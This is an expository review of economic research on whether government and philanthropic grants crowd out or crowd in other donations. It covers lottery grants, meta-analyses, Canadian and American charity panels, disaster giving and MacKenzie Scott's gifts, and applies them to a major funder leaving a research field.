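Charities that narrowly win a grant should be similar to those that narrowly miss one. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, used this idea to study 5,071 applications to a UK lottery programme. Assessors scored each application on seven criteria, but committees didn't have to follow the scores and sometimes funded a charity over a higher-scoring one. The study therefore compared applicants whose scores fell in the range where the same meeting accepted some charities and rejected others.

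This design assumes that committees decided these close cases for reasons unrelated to the charities' future income, such as a wish to spread money between regions. The incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants had followed similar trends beforehand, which supports the assumption. Andreoni and colleagues concede that a committee could still have known something about a charity's prospects that the scores didn't show.

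Their results also depend a lot on when income is measured. The table gives the rise in a charity's total income for each £1 awarded, based on all applicants in each size group.

| Period | Income £10,000–£100,000 | Income £100,000–£1m |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the award | £0.22 | £0.24 |
| One year later | £0.35 | £0.34 |
| Two years later | £0.30 | £0.35 |
| First three years together | £0.88 | £0.93 |
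| First five years together | £1.00 | £1.64 |

Over five years, the smaller charities' incomes rose by the full amount of the grant. The medium-sized charities' incomes appear to have risen by more, though that could be chance. Measured over only the first year, the grants might seem to have displaced other income worth 78% of their value at the smaller charities, because the lottery could pay a grant over as long as three years and most of the money hadn't arrived yet.

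The comparison can also go wrong if the same donors support both groups. If a foundation moves £50,000 from a winner to a loser, the gap between them changes by £100,000. The estimate of crowding out would then be twice what the winner lost, even though the field as a whole had lost nothing.

These figures describe what happens to an organisation that gains a grant. A rejected applicant hasn't lost an existing grant, so it may not have staff to lay off or commitments to break. Comparing charities that narrowly won renewal of a grant with those that narrowly missed it would come closer to measuring the effect of a cut. But when a funder leaves altogether, no charity wins renewal, so there is no comparison group.

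### Laboratory and survey experiments

Researchers can remove the bias from omitted need by randomly assigning people to situations. In one laboratory game that IZA describes, each donor divides money with an anonymous partner. Some donors start with $18 and a partner who has $2, and others start with $15 and a partner who has $5. The second version mimics taxing the donor $3 to fund a grant to the partner. A donor who cares only about the final division, and would give at least $3 in the first version, should give exactly $3 less in the second.

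The game shows how individuals respond when they know exactly what has happened. Applying the result elsewhere assumes that people treat a few dollars from an experimenter like their own savings and would notice a real grant. The review *Government support and charitable donations* (2017) finds that for each extra dollar of government support, giving falls by an average of 64 cents in such experiments but rises by 6 cents in other studies. The other studies' failure to account for need may explain some of that gap, and so may the artificial setting of the experiments.

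Survey experiments can use real cuts. *Can charitable donations compensate for a reduction in government funding?* (2020) tested 2,458 people's willingness to give to a large Dutch charity. Telling them about actual cuts to its government funding increased the number who chose to donate, mostly among people who had understood the information. This is direct evidence that not knowing about a cut can keep people from helping to replace the money. But the number of donors doesn't measure how much of the lost money they would replace, and the experiment excluded other foundations and the charity's own fundraising.

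### Event studies and synthetic controls

An event study follows an affected group and a comparison group year by year, before and after an event. It assumes that the two groups would have stayed on parallel paths without the event. *Do Crises Increase Parochial Behavior?* (2026) used this method to compare donations to local and non-local charities in England and Wales during the Covid pandemic. The two groups had not diverged significantly before 2020. Donations then rose for both, but more for local charities, and the rise was larger in the first year than in the second.

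That was a sudden change in need, not a funder's cut, but a study of a funder's exit could use the same method. It could measure how much of the lost money other donors replaced for the former grantees by comparing them with similar organisations the funder never supported, and how much they replaced for the whole field by comparing it with other fields.

When no single field is similar enough, researchers can combine several into a "synthetic control". They choose weights so that the mixture matches the affected field before the exit. For example, other donors might give $20m to the affected field before the exit and $20m each to fields A and B, with a mixture of 60% A and 40% B following its past ups and downs most closely. After the exit, A receives $22m and B receives $27m:

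(0.6 × $22m) + (0.4 × $27m) = $24m

If other donors now give the affected field $26m, and the departing funder used to give it $10m, the estimated replacement rate is 0.2.

The exit must not affect the comparison fields, which is difficult to ensure when they share donors with the affected field. If donors moved $1m from A to the affected field, A would have received $23m without the exit. The mixture should then have come to $24.6m, which makes the true rate for the field 0.14. Money that the departing funder itself moves into A or B can also distort the estimate if it changes what others give there.

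### Surveys of grantees

Researchers can also ask former grantees how much money they found after the funder's exit, and how much of it they would have received anyway. Grantees may know about pledges and negotiations that don't appear in public records. But they have to guess what donors would otherwise have done, and those who worked hard to find new support may overestimate how much their own efforts mattered.

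Surveys measure how much of its lost funding each organisation replaced. Adding up the answers overstates replacement across the field if some of the new money used to go to other organisations in it. To detect this, a survey would also need to cover those organisations, even if the departing funder had never supported them.

### Why small fields are harder to study

A funder's exit from a field is one observation, however many grantees it affects. A study of 50 former grantees can show which kinds of organisation recovered best, but not whether the field as a whole would have done better without the exit, because all 50 went through the same recession or boom. The yearly figures for nuclear security, which the MacArthur Foundation left, have this limitation.

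Synthetic controls have the same problem. To check whether a result could be due to chance, researchers usually pretend that a funder had left each comparison field and see how often they find an equally large change. With nine comparison fields, even the most extreme result would only rank first out of ten, which would happen by chance 10% of the time.

A few large grants can also dominate the records of a small field. If a database enters a three-year, $9m grant in the year the funder approved it, the field appears to receive $9m and then nothing for two years, even though the grantee receives $3m a year. Spreading the grant over its payment dates solves this problem, but public databases often don't include those dates. Charities in England and Wales also choose when their financial years begin and end, so a figure for "2020" may include almost none of the pandemic or most of it.

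A database can count money twice when it passes through a regrantor. A foundation might give $5m to a regrantor, which passes it on to laboratories, and a database that lists both steps would show $10m. When the foundation stops, both entries disappear. The regrantor then looks like another donor that has withdrawn $5m, and the replacement rate appears to be −1, even though no independent donor has changed its giving.

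Health aid has a similar problem. Murray and colleagues explain that the World Health Organization's figures for government health spending include aid that passes through the government, so researchers have to subtract it. If they overestimate the aid by $1m, they underestimate the government's own spending by $1m, and will think aid has displaced government money when it hasn't.

Sometimes a database changes its definition of the field. If it starts counting an existing $4m university programme in the year a funder leaves, other donors appear to have added $4m. A grantee can cause the same confusion by describing its old work in new terms to attract a different kind of funder.

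Organisations that close tend to disappear from the data, which makes replacement look higher than it is. Suppose ten grantees lose $1m each. Six replace $800,000 each, and the other four find nothing and close. A survey of the survivors would show a replacement rate of 80%, but the true rate is 48%. In the lottery study, income figures five years after the decision were available for 89% of successful applicants but only 76% of unsuccessful ones. Some of the missing charities may have stayed open but not filed their accounts. Charities can also drop out of the data when their income falls below a reporting threshold, and those charities are more likely to have lost donations.

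Many funders announce an exit years before their last payment, so it is hard to know which year to use as the baseline. Suppose a foundation announces in 2024 that it will end its $10m a year in funding in 2027. Other donors give $20m in 2024, $22m in 2025, $24m in 2026 and $26m in 2027. Comparing 2027 with 2026 gives a replacement rate of 0.2, and comparing it with 2024 gives 0.6. If the announcement caused all of the growth, 0.6 is right. But if other donors would have increased their giving by $2m a year anyway, the true rate is zero.

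### When a study finds no effect

Dieleman and Hanlon detected no effect when health aid fell, but the interval around that result was very wide. For a $10m cut, it would range from other funders withdrawing $6.7m of their own money to adding $11.7m. The data are consistent with no replacement, but also with governments restoring money at the same rate they withdrew it when aid rose.

Such a result is easy to overstate. The abstract of *Three Essays on Government Health Expenditure*, a thesis on the same question, states that a reduction in aid "does not lead to the replacement" of government resources. A study can support that claim only if its interval is narrow enough to exclude any replacement large enough to matter.

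An interval from −0.1 to 0.1, for example, would be good evidence that other funders replace little or nothing. Precision generally improves with the square root of the amount of independent data, so narrowing Dieleman and Hanlon's interval that far would take about 85 times as much data. A study of one exit can't reach that precision by adding grantees, because they all share the same event.

### What a convincing study would need

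Murray and colleagues say that tracing displaced health aid would require data for every country and year on aid by sector and recipient, government spending by sector, and tax revenue. Much of this data doesn't exist. The International Monetary Fund breaks down spending by sector for very few countries, and about 40% of the country-years are missing from its main reports on tax revenue. Records of aid are better. Patenaude (2019) assembled 237,656 individual donor transactions from 30 source countries to 174 recipients for *Do changes in development assistance for health crowd out domestic investment*.

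A study of one funder's exit would need a similar list of payments, showing the donor, the recipient, the date and the years each payment covers. The list should also identify money that one listed funder received from another, so that researchers count regrants only once. It should run from several years before the announcement to several years after the last payment and define the field the same way throughout. It must include organisations that closed and organisations that the departing funder never supported.

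Researchers would also need to know what the same donors gave to other causes to distinguish new money from money moved from those causes. Similar records for comparison fields would help them estimate what would have happened if the funder had stayed. The grantees' accounts would show how much they spent on fundraising and whether they kept their staff. The funder's reasons for leaving would help researchers separate the effects of its exit from those of a shock that affected everyone.

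The most useful evidence might be the budgets other donors had set before they heard about the exit. If a foundation had planned to give the field $3m and gave $4m after the announcement, the extra $1m is a reasonable first estimate of its response. Its board may have changed the plan for other reasons, so researchers should also ask why the amount changed. Foundations rarely publish such plans, but a researcher who hears about an exit early could ask the main donors for theirs and record a forecast of the field's funding before any replacement money arrives.

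## Do government grants reduce private giving?

Researchers have produced hundreds of estimates of how private donations respond to government grants, and these differ even on whether donations rise or fall. De Wit and Bekkers collected many of them in *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier studies. About two-thirds showed crowding out, where donations fall as grants rise, and one-third showed crowding in, where donations rise with grants.

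Most of this evidence comes from increases in funding. Laboratory games force people to contribute more, and the British study of lottery grants follows charities that won money. The large American and Canadian studies include years when a charity's grants fell, but they combine them with years when grants rose and estimate a single response. When de Wit and colleagues write that charities in these studies fundraise more after losing government money, they are describing that same estimate in reverse.

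### Averages across studies

The average effect of government support on private giving depends heavily on the study method. For each extra dollar of government support, private giving falls by an average of 64 cents in experiments but rises by an average of 6 cents in other studies.

An average can be positive even when most estimates are negative, because a few large positive estimates can outweigh many small negative ones. Two estimates of −20 cents and one of +60 cents, for example, average about +7 cents.

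The methods may give different results partly because the games are artificial and partly because the other studies don't account for need. Combining many studies doesn't solve the second problem, because an error that most of them share will also appear in their average.

De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to show crowding out than studies of direct government spending, the opposite of what many researchers had argued. One possible reason is that donors see a subsidy, unlike spending on a public programme, as a sign that the government approves of a particular charity. Support from central government was associated with higher donations, but measures that combined several levels of government tended to be associated with lower ones.

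A second meta-analysis, *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* (Lu, 2016), reached a similar overall result. It combined 637 estimates from 60 studies and found a correlation of about 0.01 to 0.06 between grants and donations. A correlation measures how closely two things move together, so this does not mean that donors add 1 to 6 cents per dollar of grants. Even at a correlation of 0.06, grants account for less than half of one per cent of the variation in donations.

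Lu's conclusion that grants have almost no effect on private giving, and that the whole debate might be unfounded, goes too far. A correlation near zero could also occur if grants reduced donations while need increased both grants and donations. In Lu's own analysis, results depended partly on whether a study had corrected for this kind of problem.

### Charities that fundraise less

The economist Abigail Payne showed in 1998 how much the bias could matter. She pointed out that donors also elect the officials who approve grants, so a popular charity can attract both donations and grants. As Andreoni and Payne describe, she used total government payments to individuals in each state to predict the grants that charities there received. Without this instrument she found no crowding out, and with it she found crowding out of about 50%. The instrument isn't perfect, since governments may pay individuals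 more when a state becomes poorer, and poverty could also affect how much people donate.

In a 2003 study, Payne and Andreoni examined how the charities themselves responded to grants, which Payne hadn't done in her earlier study. They followed 233 arts organisations and 534 social service organisations over 14 years. An extra $1,000 in grants led the arts organisations to spend $265 less on fundraising and the social service organisations $54 less. Grants reduced fundraising by about half among the arts organisations and by about a third among the social service organisations.

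Their 2011 study of 8,062 American charities put the two parts together. It estimated that an extra grant dollar reduced donations by 75.7 cents and fundraising spending by 14.1 cents, and that each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64. These three figures show how much of the fall in donations came from donors reacting to the grant itself:

direct response = total response − (return on fundraising × change in fundraising)

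= −0.757 − (5.64 × −0.141) ≈ +0.04

When a charity receives a $1,000 grant, it raises less money from donors because it cuts back on fundraising, and it loses about $798 in donations as a result. Donors respond to the grant itself by giving about $41 more. The charity also saves $141 on fundraising, so it ends up with $384 more for its work.

The estimated return of $5.64 per dollar of fundraising is in line with what charities say they aim for. A fundraising guide that Andreoni and Payne cite recommends raising $3 to $10 for each dollar spent, and the watchdog group Charity Navigator reported a median of $10. But if charities under-report their fundraising costs, the true return is lower. The estimate may also be closer to the average return than to the return on the last dollar spent, and a charity that cuts back would presumably give up its least productive fundraising first. If each dollar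 cut had brought in only $3, the $141 cut in fundraising would explain $423 of the lost donations, and donors themselves would have withdrawn the other $334.

The estimate of the donors' own response also depends on which charities are included. It changes from $41 more in giving to $358 less when environmental charities are added, and to $182 more when food charities are left out. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the errors in the three estimates were independent, the 95% interval would run from donors giving about $800 less to about $880 more. The errors are probably related, which could make the interval narrower. The study provides good evidence that reduced fundraising causes much of the crowding out, but it can't establish that donors ignore grants.

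American charities' tax returns also combine gifts from individuals, estates, companies and other nonprofits into a single figure. If donations fall after a charity wins a government grant, the returns don't show whether one foundation withdrew its support or a thousand people stopped sending cheques.

### Foundations and other charities

Canadian charities report their income in more detail, so researchers can separate some of these donors. In the first version of their Canadian study, Andreoni and Payne found that individuals' gifts hardly changed, and they traced the loss to foundations, other charities and fundraising events such as galas.

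A later version, *Crowding Oot* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013), covers about twice as many charities, and its results are less clear-cut. It uses up to 15 years of records from social welfare and community charities outside Quebec and the northern territories. It predicts each charity's government funding from how long its province's members of the federal parliament had served, which may affect where public money goes. Andreoni and Payne tried four combinations of these length-of-service measures. The table shows the estimated change, in cents, for each extra dollar of government funding.

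| Combination of instruments | Individuals' gifts | Fundraising events | Foundations and other charities | All private income | Fundraising spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19 | −55 | −15 | −86 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | −51 | −17 | −84 | −10 |
| 3 | −29 | −27 | −27 | −83 | −22 |
| 4 | −36 | −32 | −30 | −98 | −20 |

Total private income falls by 83 to 98 cents across all the combinations. Foundations and other charities account for 15 to 30 cents of this. Andreoni and Payne describe that as about a third of the crowding out, which fits the third and fourth combinations, but the share is a fifth or less in the first two. Individuals' gifts fall by 19 to 36 cents, so they no longer look unchanged.

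These institutional funders matter most for a small research field, and their response to government grants is large compared with what they give. The average charity in the study received about $88,000 a year from government and $13,600 from foundations and other charities, in 2001 Canadian dollars. If its government funding rose by 10%, these funders would give it $1,300 to $2,600 less, a fall of 10% to 19%.

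Andreoni and Payne suggest that foundations respond to government grants because they know more about charities than individuals do. Foundations can see that a charity has won a grant and may decide that it needs their money less. They also have less need to treat the grant as evidence of quality, whereas an individual who knows little about the charity may find the grant reassuring and give more.

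The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that income fell, because charities that receive grants may also apply to fewer foundations. Separating the two causes requires an estimate of how much charities cut their fundraising, and the last column of the table shows how uncertain that estimate is. Andreoni and Payne chose the estimate of 22 cents because it was the most statistically significant of the four. Even so, it is not significant at the usual 5% level, and picking the most significant of several estimates tends to favour one that is too large.

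They also found that each dollar spent on fundraising brought in $5.11. At that rate, a charity that spent 22 cents less on fundraising would lose $1.12, more than the entire fall in its private income. They concluded that reduced fundraising explained all of the crowding out, and that donors as a whole responded to grants by giving slightly more. But under the first combination's estimate of a 2-cent cut, reduced fundraising would explain only 10 cents of the loss, and donors would have withdrawn the other 76 cents themselves.

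Even with the 22-cent figure, the direct response of foundations and other charities is hard to estimate precisely. Reduced fundraising explains about 16 cents of the fall in their giving, which leaves between 1 and 14 cents for their own decisions to give less. The records don't show how much charities spent on approaching each type of donor, so this split also assumes that charities divide their fundraising budgets efficiently, with the last dollar spent bringing in the same amount from every type.

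Andreoni's later overview attributes only 64% of the Canadian crowding out to reduced fundraising. Because the instruments vary between just nine provinces, the true margins of error may be wider than reported, as the 2013 paper partly acknowledges.

### Lottery winners and young charities

Andreoni and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their British study of lottery applicants. They found that winning a grant raised the average income of small charities (£10,000 to £100,000 a year) by about 50% in the years after the award, and that of medium-sized charities (£100,000 to £1m) by about 20%. These figures include the grant itself. Charities with incomes above £1m showed no clear change, but for the largest ones the typical grant was less than 1% of a year's income, so the study could hardly have detected any crowding out.

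The case for crowding in rests on the medium-sized charities, whose total income rose by £1.64 over five years for each £1 awarded. The increase was smaller when the comparison covered only applicants whose scores meant the committee could have decided either way. In that comparison, income rose by 48p in the first three years, significantly less than the £1 awarded, and by £1.11 over five years, with a 95% interval from about 21p to £2.01.

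The 48p figure has two possible explanations. Winners may have lost other income worth about half the grant, or unsuccessful applicants may have found about half the money elsewhere. Both probably happened to some extent. The second would be evidence of replacement, although the unsuccessful applicants wanted money for a project, usually a new one, and had not lost funding they already depended on. The study used total income, so it can't show which donors changed their giving.

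The close comparison makes little difference for small charities. Their income rose by 87p for each £1 of grant over three years and 97p over five, so other funders neither withdrew nor added much.

Grants may also have helped charities survive. Successful applicants were about 27% less likely to disappear from the income records in any given period, after adjusting for differences such as size and assessment scores. The unadjusted difference was smaller and not statistically significant. If some of the missing charities had closed, the income figures understate how much the grants helped.

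Andreoni and colleagues give several reasons why their results differ from those in North America. They analysed charities of different sizes separately and followed them for years after the award, and most of the grants paid for new activities. Size probably isn't the main reason. The Canadian charities received an average of about $49,000 a year in private income and $88,000 from government, so many would have counted as small or medium-sized in Britain, yet their private income still fell by most of the value of their grants.

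The purpose of the grants seems more important. A charity that wins a grant to open a new advice centre still has to raise as much as before for its existing work, but a grant that pays for existing work lets it fundraise less. Purpose could also matter after a cut, because losing a grant for a separate project harms a charity's other work less than losing money for its core staff.

Heutel's *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* also found crowding in, although it used American tax records like those behind the 76% crowding-out estimate. The effect was larger for younger charities, as the signalling theory predicts.

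This prediction is more specific than a simple link between grants and donations, so the result gives the theory some support. But young charities may also grow faster, and growth can bring in more grants and donations without either causing the other. The paper also tested for the reverse effect and found no evidence that governments changed their grants in response to private donations. However, De Wit and colleagues cite two studies of American universities in which governments reduced their funding as private gifts rose.

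### Why the results differ

Estimates of crowding out are higher when they correct for need. In both the American and Canadian panels, an ordinary regression showed little or no crowding out, while regressions using instruments gave estimates of 76% for the American panel and 83% to 98% for the Canadian one. The uncorrected estimates were probably too low, but the corrected ones may be too high if the instruments also affect donations other than through grants.

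The corrected estimates are close to the 64 cents found in laboratory games, but the games can't confirm the American and Canadian results because they measure a different effect. Players in a game reduce their own contributions, and nobody is fundraising. In Andreoni and Payne's account, real donors hardly react to the grant, and giving falls because the charity cuts back on fundraising.

How much donors know about the funding explains part of this difference. IZA describes a study which found that American states' use of lottery revenue to fund education reduced private donations to education by 8%. Advertising that told people the lottery was paying for schools may have caused some of the fall. Few grants to charities get that much publicity. The British lottery also spreads its money over many causes, through bodies independent of the government, so donors have less reason to think a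 particular charity already has the money it needs.

Another study that IZA describes used a 1986 American tax reform that made giving more expensive for many donors. People cut their gifts more when they thought a charity had plenty of money from other sources, which suggests that donors consider a charity's other income when they know about it. After a grant ends, they might keep treating the charity as well funded until someone tells them otherwise.

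Donors also have different reasons to respond to a government grant. Taxpayers may feel they have already contributed to the charity through the government. De Wit and colleagues point out that this doesn't apply to foundations in the many countries where they are untaxed. If one of these foundations gives less after a government grant, the more likely reason is that the charity needs the money less. The foundation could respond in the same way to a grant from another foundation, and perhaps give more when that grant ends.

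The effect may also depend on who provides the large grant. De Wit and colleagues cite experimental evidence that business funding reduces individual donations, possibly because donors worry about corporate influence. They suggest that donors may view government or foundation money more favourably. Nearly all the estimates above concern government grants, while the largest funder in AI safety is philanthropic.

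Research funding may be closer to the cases in which government grants increase private giving. Andreoni and colleagues mention another of Payne's studies, in which government grants to universities increased private donations to them. Most private donors can't assess a laboratory's work, so they have more reason to rely on a grant as a sign of quality than donors to a local food bank do. If that was why they gave, they might give less after the grant ended.

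The studies also measure effects over different lengths of time. The American and Canadian estimates compare grants and donations within the same year. If a charity skips a fundraising campaign in the year it wins a grant but runs the next one as usual, a same-year estimate would show heavy crowding out, and a five-year estimate would show much less. The British results suggest this pattern, although part of the later rise occurred because the lottery paid out its grants over several years.

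All of these estimates are less reliable for large changes in grants. The average charity in the American study received about $905,000 a year in grants and spent $91,000 on fundraising. If it lost all its grants and spent another 14.1 cents on fundraising for each dollar lost, its fundraising budget would rise by about $128,000, to 2.4 times its previous level. To recover 75.7 cents of each lost dollar, it would have to increase its donations by 87%. The study estimated responses to ordinary changes in charities' grants, so it gives little reason to expect that fundraising would still bring in more than $5 per dollar after such a large expansion.

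## Does a gift to one charity come at another's expense?

When a charity makes up for a lost grant by fundraising harder, its donors may simply be giving it money that they would otherwise have given to other charities. Economists call this substitution. The substitution rate is the amount donors take from other causes for each extra dollar they give to one. Suppose a foundation cuts $25m from a field and other donors add $10m, so the field's replacement rate is 0.4. If those donors gave $5m less to other causes, the substitution rate is 0.5, and the replacement rate across all giving is:

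0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

If every donor gave away a fixed amount each year, each extra dollar given to one charity would mean a dollar less for others, a substitution rate of 1. Even if other donors replaced all the money a field had lost, they would replace none of the loss in total giving.

Researchers have studied whether giving to one charity reduces giving to others after disasters, matching offers and very large gifts. All of these raised giving to some charities. None of the studies tracked donors through a funder's cut. Like a disaster, a cut creates a sudden need, but far fewer people hear about it.

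### Tornadoes and disaster appeals

*Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) uses American tax records to test whether people give more in total after a deadly tornado. Tornadoes suit this test because they strike unpredictably and damage a small area, so most people in the state hear about the disaster without losing anything themselves. The study covers 327 deadly tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. It compares the donations that people in about 27,000 postal areas claimed as tax deductions in years with and without tornado deaths elsewhere in their state.

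In areas more than 20 miles from a tornado's path, each additional death raised total giving by an estimated $2.21m. If donors had fixed budgets for giving, the total would not have changed. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about $70,000 to $4.35m, but it is evidence that at least some of the money was new.

A rise in the total doesn't rule out partial substitution, since donors might have given $3m to tornado victims and $0.8m less to other charities. Deryugina and Marx therefore checked the income of charities in the donors' own areas and found no fall. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that substitution rates above 16% were inconsistent with their data. But they couldn't test for losses at charities in other states, so they would have missed a Missouri donor skipping a gift to a research institute in Boston.

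Only about 30% of American households itemise their deductions, so the tax records leave out most small donors. Those records still cover about 84% of the money individuals give, which makes them more informative about the larger donors a field would need after a major funder cuts back.

These donors responded mainly to disasters in their own state. Deaths in other states had no clear effect on giving, even when they were just as near. Deryugina and Marx suggest that people may see more news about their own state or feel closer to those who live there. A research field that loses its main funder may get little news coverage, and few donors may feel close to it, so it would probably attract less new money than the tornadoes did.

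Donations to other charities can also fall for a while without those charities losing anything over the year. This happened after six British appeals for international disasters between 2009 and 2014, which Scharf and colleagues studied, because donors gave to other charities earlier than they otherwise would have. According to Deryugina and Marx, the study found no net effect on other charities over 20 weeks. Suppose a charity normally raises £100,000 every five weeks. After an appeal, it raises £110,000 in the first five weeks, £100,000 in the next five, and £95,000 in each of the two five-week periods after that. A researcher who looked only at the last ten weeks would conclude that the appeal had cost the charity £10,000, but it raised its usual £400,000 over the full 20 weeks.

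The shift in timing suggests that donors treat gifts as partly interchangeable. In Scharf and colleagues' model, this shift can occur only if the warm glow from one gift can replace the warm glow from a later gift or a gift to another charity. The appeals reached the whole country at once, so their study had no unaffected donors to use as a comparison, a weakness the tornado study avoids.

Political donations seem to fall after disasters. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, while political donations fell by 18.8%. How much of the Red Cross's gain this offsets depends on how much each normally received. If the Red Cross normally received $10m and campaigns $5m, campaigns would lose $0.94m, or 27% of the $3.49m the Red Cross gained. If campaigns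 normally received $20m, they would lose $3.76m, more than the Red Cross gained. Some donors may also have given to campaigns later, which a six-week comparison would miss.

### Classroom projects and household budgets

If donors do substitute, they should be most likely to do so between charities that do similar work. Meer (2017), in *Does fundraising create new giving?*, tested this on DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects. Some requests qualified for matching grants, which add money to each donor's gift. Meer could observe, and therefore control for, all the characteristics that determined whether a request qualified. Without those controls, comparing matched and unmatched requests could mislead, because funders might have chosen to match the most appealing ones.

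The matches increased giving to the requests that qualified, and Meer found no sign that similar requests received less, either at the time or later. This suggests that a charity trying to replace a lost grant may not draw donations away from similar charities. However, the data come from a single website, so if a donor gave more there and less to a local food bank, the extra gift would look like new money. Classroom requests are also small enough that a household could support an extra one without noticeably cutting anything else.

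In *Does One Charitable Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?* (2011), Reinstein used a survey that asked the same American households several times between 2001 and 2007 about their gifts to different types of charity. Households that gave more to one type generally gave more to others too, as we would expect if some people are richer or more generous. But within the same household over time, gifts to different types of charity often moved in opposite directions, particularly among larger donors.

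A rise in income would raise all of a household's gifts, so these opposite movements are some evidence of substitution. But they could also come from changing tastes. If a family leaves its church and starts giving to an environmental group, the new gift didn't cause the cut in the old one. In an earlier version, Reinstein tried to address this using college reunions, which prompt graduates to give to their old universities for reasons unrelated to their other causes, and found significant substitution. However, reunions could affect other giving directly if paying for travel and a hotel leaves people with less to donate.

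### Is there an altruism budget?

*The Altruism Budget* (Gee and Meer, 2019) reviewed research on whether people set aside a limited amount for helping others. Such a budget could arise through "mental accounting", in which people divide their money into accounts for different purposes and rarely move it between them. A household that puts $2,000 a year in its charity account would pay for a disaster gift by giving less to other charities, even if it could easily afford to give more. Gee and Meer concluded that the evidence on whether the budget is fixed or flexible was "decidedly mixed".

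Researchers also ask what counts as part of a donor's giving budget, including whether an act must be completely unselfish to count. The answer can change whether a donation looks new. For example, the Red Cross's extra donations after a foreign disaster may all look new if the budget covers only charities, but including political donations may show that some of the money would otherwise have gone to campaigns.

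The share of income that Americans give away could stay fairly constant, as it has for a long time, even if disasters attracted a lot of new money. Its stability is therefore weak evidence that people have a fixed budget for giving. The tornadoes in Deryugina and Marx's study killed roughly 80 people a year. At $2.21m in new donations per death, they would add about $180m a year. That is roughly 0.1% of the $173 billion to $226 billion that Americans deducted annually in charitable gifts, which is too little to notice in the national figures.

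Many laboratory experiments find that people give less to one charity when they have a reason to give to another. But participants usually divide a set sum among a few charities in a single session, which makes their budgets look more fixed than they are. Surveys may have the opposite bias. Deryugina and Marx cite one in which nearly 80% of American households said that giving to disaster relief had not affected their other gifts, but they point out that people may be reluctant to admit cutting a donation.

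The tornado study is the strongest evidence against a completely fixed budget because it measures total giving and has a comparison group. It doesn't contradict Reinstein's results, because households could add some new money after a disaster and still pay for most planned gifts by reducing others. A gift to replace a lost research grant is probably more like a planned gift than a disaster donation, especially for large donors, who would discuss it with the grantee and fit it in among other commitments.

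### A famous matching donor

Donors may also respond to who the funder is. Karlan and List (2012), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, tested this with TechnoServe, an anti-poverty charity. The charity sent letters offering to match donations. Some named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the matching donor, while others left the donor anonymous. The letters naming the foundation raised more money.

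When letters named the foundation as the matching donor, the share of people who gave was 80% higher than with letters that didn't mention a match (0.9% instead of 0.5%). The average gift didn't change, according to a summary of the results by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. This comparison combines the effect of the match with that of the foundation's name, so the comparison with an anonymous matching donor is better evidence about the name alone. In a later version of the paper, Karlan and List reported that the effect of the name lasted beyond the matching period, which suggests that donors had learned something about TechnoServe and weren't only responding to a temporary offer.

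Karlan and List think donors took the Gates Foundation's name as a sign of TechnoServe's quality, as the theory of lead donors predicts, but they don't rule out other explanations. The effect was strongest among people who had already given to other poverty charities that the foundation supported. These people may trust the foundation's judgement most, but they could also have cut their gifts to those charities to give to TechnoServe. The increase in donations to TechnoServe doesn't show whether they did.

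In another field experiment, reported in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, Rondeau and List found that "challenge gifts" increased donations but matching gifts did not. A challenge gift is a sum that a lead donor gives regardless of what others do. Both experiments added a large donor's support, so neither shows how many of the donors who followed would stop giving if that donor withdrew.

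### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

Over five years the American philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations, with no conditions on how they spent it. Many people in the nonprofit world feared that other funders would decide these organisations no longer needed their money. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies and advises funders, surveyed recipients over three years to find out whether this happened. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) describes the last survey, which covered 813 recipients. Their median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the previous year's budget.

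Half of these organisations' leaders said the gift had made fundraising easier, 38% said it had made no difference and 13% said it had made fundraising harder. Between 68% and 75%, depending on the year of the gift, believed it had not caused them to lose any funders. Only 7% said a funder had explicitly told them it was stopping its support because of the gift.

Recipients' behaviour may explain part of this. The American charities in Andreoni and Payne's study cut their fundraising after winning government grants, but Scott's recipients expanded theirs. Tax filings show that the median recipient spent 40% more on fundraising two years after the gift than in the year before it, while fundraising spending at comparable organisations changed little. About 61% of recipients had cited the gift to other funders as evidence of their credibility.

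The answers are less informative about funders who quietly gave less. The questionnaire first asked leaders whether they believed they had lost a funder, and only those who answered "yes", not those who were unsure, saw the question about being explicitly told. If the 7% refers to everyone who answered the earlier question, about 55 organisations had heard this from a funder; if it refers only to those who saw the later question, fewer than 20 had. Either way, the figure leaves out funders that reduced their grants without stopping them, gave another reason for leaving, or would have started giving if Scott hadn't.

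Recipients may also judge Scott's gifts generously. The response rate was 43%. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues could check whether organisations' size or location affected whether they responded, but not whether those with problems were less likely to respond. They disclose that their own organisation received $10m from Scott, although other donors paid for the study.

The tax filings avoid some of these problems. Two years after the gift, recipients' median revenue was almost $5m higher than that of similar organisations that received no gift. But Scott's team had looked for stable finances, good track records and experienced leaders, so the recipients might have grown faster anyway. Only the early recipients had two years of later filings, and in the survey the 2020 recipients tended to be larger than the later ones. The revenue figures also include earned income, so they don't measure how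 much other funders gave.

A separate survey asked 243 foundation leaders how they would react to a gift from Scott. Only 16% said it would make them less likely to fund the recipient, although 53% worried that funders in general might think recipients no longer needed their money. Even 16% could affect many organisations, because a charity with five foundation funders picked at random would have a 58% chance of having at least one in that 16%. But the question was hypothetical, and foundations that felt less inclined to give might still do so.

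None of these surveys covered other charities that might compete with the recipients for funding. If a food bank used Scott's gift to win a new foundation grant, it would report that fundraising had become easier, but a food bank that missed out on that grant wouldn't appear in the survey. The results suggest that a large gift rarely drives away the recipient's own funders, but they can't show whether those funders gave more in total.

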